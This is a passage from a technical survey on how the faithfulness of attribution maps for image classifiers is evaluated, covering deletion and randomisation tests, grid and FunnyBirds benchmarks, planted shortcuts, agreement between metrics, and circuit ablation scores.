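Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid mask leakage by choosing the mask independently of the image, so its position carries no information about the class. Before testing, they fine-tune the classifier on ImageNet with one randomly chosen square patch blanked out in half of the training images. They use the same fine-tuned network to test every attribution method.

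They then delete each patch of a test image in turn, record how far the class logit falls, and compare the drops with the map's total attribution in each patch. The *in-domain single-deletion score* is the average rank correlation over $N$ images:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A_{n,m}\big\rangle_m,\; \big\langle S_c(x_n) - S_c(x_n^{(m)})\big\rangle_m\Big).$$

Here $A_{n,m}$ is the attribution in patch $m$ of image $x_n$, $x_n^{(m)}$ is that image without the patch, and $r$ compares the order of the two lists. Only the order counts, so a more confident network doesn't automatically get a better score, and the test can compare different networks.

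After fine-tuning, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact images and from 41.94% to 53.97% on images with the most damaging patch removed. The loss from removing that patch therefore shrank from 34 percentage points to 23. About a third of the original loss may have been due to distribution shift, although the network may also have learned to rely more on the rest of the image.

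Among 23 attribution methods, those built into specially designed networks did best. One such network, BagNet, classifies an image by combining evidence from small patches. Signed attributions also often outperformed absolute values, whereas squaring the attributions had helped in ROAR. The two results are compatible. Suppose deleting each of four patches separately lowers the logit by 3, 1, 0 and −1, and a map gives the patches 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.7. The rank correlation between the map and the logit drops is 0.8. Taking absolute values ranks the last patch first, and the correlation falls to −0.4. ROAR measures only whether a pixel carries information, so keeping the sign can hurt there by ranking informative pixels with negative attributions last.

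The score can't measure detail within a patch, although rankings were similar with 16 and 64 patches. The test also deletes only one patch at a time, so when a photograph contains the same evidence twice, both copies may appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a necessary simplification. They also concede that fine-tuning could change the network's behaviour, in which case the maps explain a slightly different classifier from the one people use. But unlike in ROAR, the same network produces the maps and undergoes the test.

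Nieradzik and Stephani (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, alter pixels instead of removing them, using adversarial perturbations, which are changes designed to mislead the classifier. Their metric was the only one to pass all their sanity checks, which used simple baseline maps. SmoothGrad ranked first among the 16 kinds of map they tested, although Hooker and colleagues had found ordinary SmoothGrad no better than a random ranking. Leakage and the preference for compact regions could have lowered SmoothGrad's score in ROAR. But adversarial perturbations usually follow the network's gradient, so this test may favour gradient-based maps, much as a test with a black reference favours methods that use black.

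## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Tests that remove pixels compare an attribution map with the network's output on an altered image, and that output is hard to interpret. An experimenter can instead design a test in which part of the correct explanation is known in advance. For example, if a network's weights are random, a map can't show anything the network learned from training. If a coloured square determines the class, a faithful map must mark the square.

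### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they recomputed the saliency maps and measured their similarity to the originals. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. Their measures included rank correlation and the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch.

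Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods failed the test, because a map that doesn't depend on what the network learned can't help anyone debug the network. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test.

Integrated gradients and *gradient × input*, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, gave mixed results. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The rank correlation between absolute attributions also stayed high, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A linear model with three pixels shows how this can happen:

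| Pixel value | Original weight | Original attribution | Random weight | New attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.08 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.5 | −0.45 |

The pixels keep the same order when ranked by absolute size, but the order reverses when their signs are included. The bright pixel dominates both maps because of its own value, so the picture remains visible in them whatever the weights are.

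Plain gradients can also trace a picture's outlines. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one convolutional layer, whose outputs pass through a ReLU and are then summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area of sky, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even if the filter is random.

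In a second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label.

Khakzar and colleagues ran the weight test on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and their pathway gradients passed. Grad-CAM also seemed sensitive, but they considered the experiment unfair to it because its maps are coarse. Each Grad-CAM map on this network has only 49 values, stretched over 50,176 pixels, so the similarity between two of these maps isn't comparable with the similarity between two detailed ones. In the original study, Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing, although SSIM stayed about equally high for both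 methods.

### What a changed map proves

A map can also change because it is noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point to one factor in the SSIM formula. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor nearly vanishes. A random number generator would therefore get an almost perfect score, although its maps contain no information about any network. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient methods do so well.

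Binder and colleagues also replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and tracked the class score. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than input gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This ranking was roughly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

Part of the explanation is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. Many networks have *skip connections*, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two neurons have activations of 10 and 1, and both get new weights from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the first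 neuron's contribution is positive, the second has only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

These arguments justify some similarity between maps while the lower layers are intact, but not a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised, as guided backpropagation's did. That result may depend on the task, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Both the input gradient and guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on these images. When a photograph has a single prominent object, trained and random networks may produce similar maps because there is only one thing to outline.

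Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a model should change its explanations. They conclude that the randomisation test can detect whether the weights affect an explanation, but can't rank the methods that pass. They suggest leaving out the part of an explanation that runs through skip connections, though this would tie the test to particular architectures.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two variants of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) and reports that both are more reliable than the original. *Smooth MPRT* averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. *Efficient MPRT* randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing maps for similarity. This avoids the bias in SSIM, but it assumes that a faithful map of a random network is more complex than one of a trained network.

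Researchers still use the original randomisation test, sometimes to support claims it cannot prove. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low correlations between maps of its new transformer before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The low correlations show that the maps depend on the model's weights, but such maps could still highlight parts of the image that the model does not use.

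### Grids in which only one cell can matter

The pointing game relies on boxes that people draw around objects, although a network may use the background as well. Böhle and colleagues avoided the boxes by joining several photographs of different classes into a grid and explaining one class at a time. In this *grid pointing game*, a map's score for the class in cell $i$ is the share of all positive attribution that falls in that cell:

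$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution in cell } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}.$$

If a map of a two-by-two grid gives the sparrow's cell 6 units of attribution and the other cells 2, 1 and 1, its score for "sparrow" is 0.6. A map that spread attribution evenly would score 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, ran this test on ImageNet networks, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Even then, the right answer isn't certain. In one grid with two dogs of different breeds, features of the second dog raised the logit for the first dog's breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be faithful even though it loses points.

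Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version, *DiFull*, in which the network processes each cell separately and each cell has its own classification head. Pixels in one cell cannot affect another cell's logits, so any attribution outside the correct cell must be an error. To catch methods that mark everything resembling the class, they put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells.

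| Method, at its usual layer | Ordinary grid | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients | little better than an even spread | nearly perfect |
| LRP, main configuration | strong | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | good | worse than on the ordinary grid |
| RISE | poor | poor |

Gradient methods do well on the disconnected grid because the gradient of a logit with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. RISE does badly because its random masks often cover pixels in several cells at once, which spreads attribution across all of them.

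Grad-CAM's error comes from averaging gradients over positions. Suppose a channel in the last layer has one position per cell, with an activation of 1 for each of the two birds and 0 elsewhere. Only the top left bird is connected to the logit, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 at the other three positions. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.25 and multiplies the whole channel by that weight, so both birds get 0.25 and the score is 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give the disconnected bird 0, for a score of 1.

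This proves that Grad-CAM can mark pixels that had no influence, but the error may not occur in ordinary use. A standard ResNet averages each channel over all positions before its final linear layer, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information. A nearly perfect score on the disconnected grid is also limited evidence, because a map that coloured the whole correct cell evenly would get a perfect score.

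The ordinary grid also compares methods that explain different parts of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last convolutional layer, the two methods performed about equally well. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a related result from the pointing game on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Averaging every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel blocks brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

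Blurring the attribution maps also changed the ranking. On VGG19, integrated gradients with a very wide blur scored higher than Grad-CAM on the ordinary grid. Blurring can't add information about the network, so the scoring rule is probably part of the reason. If a cell contains scattered attributions of +5 and −5, its net contribution is zero, but the score counts the +5 and ignores the −5. A wide blur cancels them before scoring. Blurring also helped gradient × input on VGG19, but not on ResNets or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

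LRP's lead has a similar caveat. Its main configuration passes relevance through most convolutional layers using only positive contributions, which suits a score that counts only positive attribution. Rao and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how much extra weight LRP gives to positive contributions, so the ranking applies only to particular LRP settings.

### FunnyBirds

A grid of photographs can show whether an attribution map marks the right photograph, but not whether it marks the right part of a bird. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of cartoon birds modelled loosely on CUB-200-2011. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail on the same neutral body.

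Because a computer draws the birds, it can redraw one without its beak instead of covering the beak with a black patch. Half of the training images have randomly chosen parts missing, so a bird without a beak resembles the training data. If the remaining parts fit several species, all of them count as equally correct labels during training. These steps remove most of the distribution shift that affects ordinary deletion tests.

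To score a map, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution within each part. A part counts as important if it gets more than a set percentage of the total. They then compute three scores between 0 and 1.

**Completeness**, a third meaning of the word in this field, measures whether the map finds enough parts without marking irrelevant ones. It combines four checks:

- The important parts should include a set that is sufficient to identify the species. If the beak and tail are sufficient and the map marks the beak and wings, it scores ½.
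- Keeping only the important parts should preserve the predicted class.
- Removing the important parts should change the predicted class.
- Parts and background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5% should not be marked.

The completeness score averages the first three checks, then averages the result with the fourth.

**Correctness** compares the map's ranking of the five parts with the drop in the logit when each part is removed. The score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so a ranking unrelated to the logit drops gets 0.5.

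The **contrastivity** test uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. If one shares the bird's beak and tail, the map for that species should give those parts more attribution than the map for the other species does.

The overall score is the mean of the three. Integrated gradients on VGG16, for instance, gets $(0.95 + 0.67 + 0.92)/3 = 0.85$.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
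|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Chefer LRP, designed for transformers | – | – | 0.86 |

BagNet, the network that combines evidence from small patches, had the highest overall score, 0.90. ProtoPNet, which explains a decision by pointing to similar patches in training images, scored 0.48. LIME, which marks regions as either important or unimportant, scored about 0.3, but only because Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for the two scores that need graded attributions. LIME's completeness was about as good as integrated gradients'.

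Grad-CAM scored highest in this group of methods on VGG16 but lower than RISE on the vision transformer, so the ranking depends on the network. Small differences in score mean little, because retraining a network changed the overall score by up to 0.039.

All the methods were weak on correctness. Integrated gradients scored 0.59 on ResNet-50, which converts back to a rank correlation of only 0.18. The best score in the comparison, 0.79 for RISE on the vision transformer, corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. So even with five parts to rank, the maps often had them in the wrong order. Hesse and colleagues think that either the methods can't convey relative importance reliably, or a map with one number per region is too simple for what these networks compute. Removing one part at a time can also make redundant parts look unimportant, as deleting single patches can.

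Only the check on sufficient parts has an answer fixed by the dataset's design. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must be using some combination of parts that identifies the species, because the background carries no information about it. The other checks only measure how the network reacts when parts are removed, though they are more trustworthy than tests that use black patches.

Real birds are harder because two sparrows may differ by a gradual change in the streaks on the breast, a detail inside a single part, and because water or reeds in a photograph can also be evidence for a species. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. That is reassuring about visual clutter, but a network has no reason to ignore a background that helps it predict the species. Training on birds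 with missing parts may also teach a network to treat parts more independently than an ordinary bird classifier would. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset doesn't fully represent natural images and recommend using it alongside tests that do.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also plant a cue in real photographs and train a network to rely on it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) did this in *Cluster Paths* with the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. In 90% of the training images, they added a red square to cats and a blue one to dogs. The small convolutional network they trained was 96.5% accurate on test images with the same pattern, but only 54% when the colours were random. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so the network relied almost entirely on colour.

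Kroeger and Bindschaedler used this network to test a new kind of explanation called a *cluster path*. For each of several layers, they record the activations on many images and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar patterns. An image's path is the list of groups it falls into, for example 0→1→1→1. Unlike a pathway in the usual sense, a cluster path doesn't select any neurons.

They propose four metrics for such paths:

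- *Path complexity* is the number of possible paths. With 2, 2, 2 and 3 groups in the four layers of the colour experiment, it is $2\times2\times2\times3 = 24$.
- *Weighted-path purity* is the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path.
- *Decision-alignment faithfulness* is how often a separate classifier, given only the path, predicts the network's output.
- *Path agreement* is the share of layers in which an image stays in the same group after a disturbance such as added noise.

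Three paths accounted for 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed colours |

The 52 cats on the "dog" path are the most informative images. Only two images on that path lacked a blue square, so at least 50 of these cats had one. By the same reasoning, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the "cat" path had a red square. The paths followed the colour of the square even when it did not match the animal, so the explanation passed this test.

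The purity scores are less informative. Purity was 0.96 on the normal test set and 0.54 with random colours, almost the same as the network's accuracy. A network that recognised cats by their ears would also have had high purity on normal images. Counting the colours on each path revealed the shortcut, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler knew to do this because they had added the colours themselves.

Decision-alignment faithfulness also does not show that a path caused the output. In a separate experiment on hair colour in celebrity photographs, it rose from 81% to about 90% as the number of groups in the final layer increased from 5 to 15. The final layer's activations nearly determine the prediction, so describing them with more groups makes the output easier to predict without showing how the network arrived at it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlations and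 a complement to causal circuit analysis. Path agreement measures stability, and a stable explanation can be wrong. On the same photographs, moderate noise lowered path agreement to 90% while accuracy was 93%.

Attribution maps also passed the colour test in the examples shown. For a cat with a red square and a dog with a blue one, several gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, put almost all the attribution inside the square. When the square was green or cyan, colours with no link to either class, the attribution scattered. These few examples don't establish a success rate, but this kind of test can expose failures. Before refinement, the AHA explainer failed a similar test by ignoring the white circle planted on images of sunglasses.

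A red square planted in the images is about the easiest kind of shortcut to find, because it is small, sharp-edged and a single colour, and it decides nearly every prediction. A bird classifier that relies partly on habitat may instead combine small contributions from the colour of the water, the shape of the reeds and the bird's own markings. A method that finds the square could still miss that combination, and the experimenter would have no planted answer to check the method's result against.

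## Whether the metrics rank attribution methods alike

In Zhang and McMillan's comparison, integrated gradients ranked first on deletion and last on insertion. Retraining and grid tests gave other rankings. Several researchers have therefore scored the same attribution maps with many metrics and measured how far the rankings agree.

### Reliability on one CIFAR-10 network

A metric is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure, which nobody can check directly without knowing the correct map. But a valid metric must also be *reliable*, meaning that it gives consistent results, so *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested reliability using statistics from psychological testing.

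They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained all 10,000 test images. They compared input gradients, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, with an edge filter as a baseline. Two of their metrics average the drop in class probability as they replace up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one starting with the most relevant pixels and the other with the least relevant. Another metric replaces single pixels and correlates each drop with the pixel's attribution.

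Each image gives one ranking of the five kinds of map. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement between these rankings, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. The highest value was 0.48, for removing the most relevant pixels first, which means the rankings differed between images 52% as much as chance would predict. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge filter, the highest value was 0.37, and alpha for the single-pixel metric was as low as 0.04.

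The average scores were nevertheless very precise, because there were many images. With alphas this low, the average ranking is a poor guide to which map is best for a particular photograph. Some of the variation in ranking between images may be real, since one method may work better on frogs and another on ships.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated pairs of metrics across images, separately for each kind of map. One metric removes the most relevant pixels first. Two versions of it that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. The correlations between this metric and the single-pixel metric were between 0.00 and 0.34.

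The correlation between the two removal orders, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, is harder to interpret. A large drop is good in one test and bad in the other, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing either score. If they didn't, the 0.77 for DeepSHAP means that the images it explained well according to one test tended to be those it explained badly according to the other. Perhaps replacing almost any 100 pixels in some photographs lowers the classifier's score.

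The average rankings also reversed. Gradient × input did best when the most relevant pixels were replaced first with the average colour, but worst when the least relevant were replaced first. The edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant were replaced first. Both give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas removes little information.

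### Rank correlation between two metrics

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, scored 15 attribution methods with nine metrics on three datasets and two networks. Three of their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how to calculate a rank correlation:

| Method | Deletion | Rank | Insertion | Rank | Difference in rank, $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.0857 | 1 | 0.1049 | 3 | −2 |
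| Integrated gradients | 0.1226 | 2 | 0.1264 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.1914 | 3 | 0.2015 | 1 | 2 |

For $n$ methods without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times(4+0+4)}{3\times 8} = -1.$$

The metrics rank these three methods in exactly opposite orders, which gives a rank correlation of −1. But three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated metrics would give this result by chance one time in six.

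The result also depends heavily on which methods are included. Across all 16 rows of that ImageNet table, which lists some methods in two versions, the correlation between deletion and insertion is 0.54. Without the four rows that use Gaussian noise as the reference, the correlation falls to 0.07. Those four did fairly well on both metrics, so including them makes the metrics appear to agree.

How well the metrics agree also depends on the network. Nine of the older methods have scores on both ResNet-50 and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. For these nine, the correlation between deletion and insertion on ImageNet is 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 0.82 on PVT-v2-B2. This fits the earlier finding on ViT-B/16, where integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM on both tests.

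### Large comparisons

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the broadest comparison. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, on 2D images, 3D scans and point clouds. The 2D images come from ImageNet, retinal scans and aerial photographs, and the networks are a ResNet50, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer. LATEC has 50 scores for each of its 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric.

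The table shows how five of the faithfulness metrics ranked five of the 17 methods on flat images. Region perturbation replaces patches instead of pixels. The "sufficiency" metric checks whether images with similar maps receive the same predicted class, so it doesn't test whether the top pixels are sufficient. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many reference images, Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values with a simple linear model, and LRP attention combines relevance scores with a transformer's attention.

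| Method | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Deletion | ROAD | "Sufficiency" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Occlusion | 16 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 10 |
| Kernel SHAP | 15 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| LRP | 14 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 17 |

Occlusion scores well on region perturbation but poorly on pixel flipping, so a researcher who reported only one of these metrics would recommend or reject it depending on which they chose. Klein and colleagues explain that region perturbation and occlusion do almost the same thing, since both cover a patch and record the change in output.

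They also tested whether the metrics' ranks for each method varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks for Kernel SHAP and expected gradients usually did. For occlusion, gradient × input, Score-CAM and DeepLIFT, the ranks varied significantly less in only about 27% of cases, counting metrics of robustness and complexity as well as faithfulness. The metrics mostly ranked Kernel SHAP poorly, so agreement among them doesn't necessarily mean that a method did well.

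In LATEC, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion correlated positively with one another and with metrics that compare attributions with changes in output, but ROAD correlated negatively with them. Part of the disagreement may come from the reference values, which also vary between metrics. Pixel flipping uses black, region perturbation uses random values and insertion starts from a blurred image.

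Klein and colleagues concluded that rankings mostly carry over between datasets and architectures. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked eight methods in 26 test cases that combined six convolutional networks, four datasets and two removal orders, and counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong. They found strong correlations in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of 9 between removal orders. When they used ROAD instead in four of the cases, they found no strong correlations either.

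The two conclusions are less contradictory than they seem. Klein and colleagues report that the correlations between architectures are positive, which is a much weaker requirement than a correlation of 0.8. If one of eight methods drops from first to fifth and the four below it each move up a place, the correlation falls to 0.76.

Duan and colleagues combine their 26 rankings into a single score, *Meta-Rank*, based on how often each method beats each of the others. A method that beats another in 20 cases and loses in 6 gets a lead of $\ln(20/6) = 1.2$. Gradient × input ranked first, followed by integrated gradients. In LATEC, gradient × input ranked only tenth of 14 for faithfulness on convolutional image classifiers. For the six methods that appear in both studies, the rank correlation between the two overall rankings is about 0.35, so combining many test cases evidently does not ensure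 that another large study will reproduce the ranking.

Some findings are more consistent. In LATEC, expected gradients ranked first for faithfulness on both convolutional networks and transformers. In Kavak and Wachinger's results, it beat integrated gradients with a black reference on deletion, insertion and *faithfulness correlation* for all six combinations of dataset and network. (Faithfulness correlation compares the total attribution of random sets of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are replaced.) Averaging over several references therefore seems better than using black alone.

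Kavak and Wachinger's own version, which averages over 16 images of random noise, came first on seven of the nine metrics. Its lead on the removal tests may be partly due to using nearly the same reference value as the tests. The noise averages to mid-grey, and the tests replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, which is close to mid-grey on ImageNet. Picard and colleagues showed that a method can gain from using the same reference as the test. The similar reference can't explain why the version's maps also changed the most when Kavak and Wachinger asked for a different class.

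An attribution method's results may not hold for another architecture or metric. Among the 14 methods that LATEC applied to every image classifier, Grad-CAM++ ranked fourth for faithfulness on convolutional networks but eleventh on the transformer. Hooker and colleagues found large gains from VarGrad when they evaluated methods by retraining, but these gains did not appear in LATEC's faithfulness scores.

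### Different properties or faulty metrics

Metrics may disagree because they measure different properties, as some pairs clearly do. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, guided backpropagation beat integrated gradients in the pointing game (0.894 against 0.773), although its maps hardly changed when Kavak and Wachinger explained a different, randomly chosen class. A map can therefore outline the object well without giving any information about the class. Deletion and insertion also differ in principle, since deletion tests necessity and insertion tests sufficiency.

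Some metrics are faulty. *Average drop* multiplies the photograph by its attribution map and measures how much the class probability falls. In 2021, Poppi and colleagues built *Fake-CAM*, a map that gives every pixel full importance except one in the corner. Multiplying by this map barely changes the photograph, so the probability barely falls and the useless map gets an excellent score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. According to *SL-CBM* (2026), a newer metric called average gain detects Fake-CAM, while average drop and the related average increase do not. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) omits average drop and average increase because of a published critique.

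LATEC's "sufficiency" metric needs several images with the same predicted class, and Klein and colleagues point out that a sample of 50 or 100 images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes will almost never contain enough of them. LRP ranked first on this metric but eleventh or lower on the other ten, so its first place deserves little weight.

Disagreement between metrics isn't enough to determine which explanation applies. Artificial cases with known answers would help, but LATEC deliberately left them out. In the earlier example of a network that outputs the larger of two equal signals, a valid test of sufficiency should pass each signal, and a valid test of necessity should reject both. A metric that gives the wrong answer is faulty, even if it agrees with the other metrics.

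Another approach is to change only a detail of the test. If two metrics disagree because they measure different properties, they should still disagree when both use the same reference value and remove patches of the same size. If they then agree, the difference in details caused the disagreement. Repeating a test on the same image with new random colours would separate noise from real differences between images.

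The evidence suggests that test details explain a good part of the disagreement. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, changing only the replacement colour reduced the correlation to as little as 0.57. Necessity and sufficiency mean the same thing for ResNet-50 and the transformer, so their meaning can't easily explain the difference between 0.27 on the first and 0.82 on the second. The two networks could store evidence with different amounts of redundancy, but convolutional networks' sensitivity to scattered gaps seems a more likely cause.

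Agreement between metrics does not prove that they are valid, either. LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost completely, yet Klein and colleagues distrust them because they treat each pixel separately and so rate a single smooth blob from Grad-CAM as more complex than scattered dots. As for usefulness, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric were all poor predictors of how much attribution maps helped people in practice.

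### What a comparison must report

Readers need to know the reference value and how a random ranking scores with that same value. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attribution maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast scans. When they blacked out patches, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.347, barely better than the random ranking's 0.355. When they instead blocked the same patches inside the transformer's attention, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. Without the random ranking, Grad-CAM would look about equally good in both tests.

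A comparison should report the order of removal, the size of each step and the share of the image removed. In *NObSP*, Caicedo and colleagues (2026) removed whole regions when testing coarse maps, because removing single pixels doesn't match the maps' resolution. A comparison should also report how it handles negative attributions. LATEC discards them, but Tomsett and colleagues removed the most negative pixels first in one test. This order hurt gradient × input and DeepSHAP on images the network classified with high confidence.

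The **model** means the architecture, the training data and the weights. The stage of training may matter less. In Duan and colleagues' example, a ResNet-18 gave nearly the same ranking after 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training.

The **target class** may be the predicted class, the correct class or no particular class. Grad-CAM's deletion score on the breast scans worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes. A map for one class therefore has an advantage when compared with a general attention map. The report should also specify whether the curves track a probability or a logit.

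Along with the number of images, researchers need to report a confidence interval and how they chose the images. Kavak and Wachinger used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, one per class, and compared methods image by image. LATEC used 50 images per dataset. Zhang and McMillan's interval of ±0.021 for 500 bird photographs would widen to about ±0.066 with 50.

Sarpong and Commey add that the report should state the attribution method's settings, including its reference and the path from reference to image. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, integrated gradients had an insertion score of 0.126 with a black reference and 0.271 with averaged noise, so the two count as different methods for this purpose.

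## Tests that isolate or delete circuits in convolutional networks

A circuit is a hypothesis about a network's internals, so researchers test it by ablating units rather than altering the input image. They keep only the circuit to test whether it is sufficient, and remove only the circuit to test whether it is necessary.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) reports isolation and deletion tests on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. Ten clients trained copies of the network on very different mixtures of classes, and a server averaged their weights. A search procedure then put a gate on each of the 448 channels and learned which gates it could close for a given class. The 24-channel frog circuit labelled every frog correctly on its own, compared with 69.3% for the full network, and removing it reduced accuracy on frogs to zero.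 The 42-channel bird circuit also labelled every bird correctly, but removing it still left an accuracy of 28.0% on birds, so other channels can evidently support that label too.

These figures count only images of the class in question. A circuit that answered "frog" to every photograph would also score 100%.

Each experiment needs a random circuit of the same size for comparison. Suppose that ablating a circuit with 10% of the channels lowers accuracy from 90% to 20%. If ablating a random 10% lowers it to 25%, the network is fragile and the circuit matters little more than a random one. If the random ablation leaves accuracy at 88%, the circuit matters much more than a random one. The random channels should come from the same layers in the same proportions, because losing 20 channels from a layer of 64 may do more harm than losing 20 from a layer of 256.

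### The normalised faithfulness score

A circuit that gives "sparrow" a logit of 9 may be excellent or useless, depending on the logit of the full network and on what is left when nothing works. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on language models, therefore measures faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(0)}{m(M) - m(0)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(C)$ the score of the circuit alone and $m(0)$ the score with everything ablated. The score can be a logit, a probability or an accuracy. If the sparrow logit is 12 in the full network, 9 with the circuit alone and 2 with everything ablated, faithfulness is $(9-2)/(12-2) = 0.7$.

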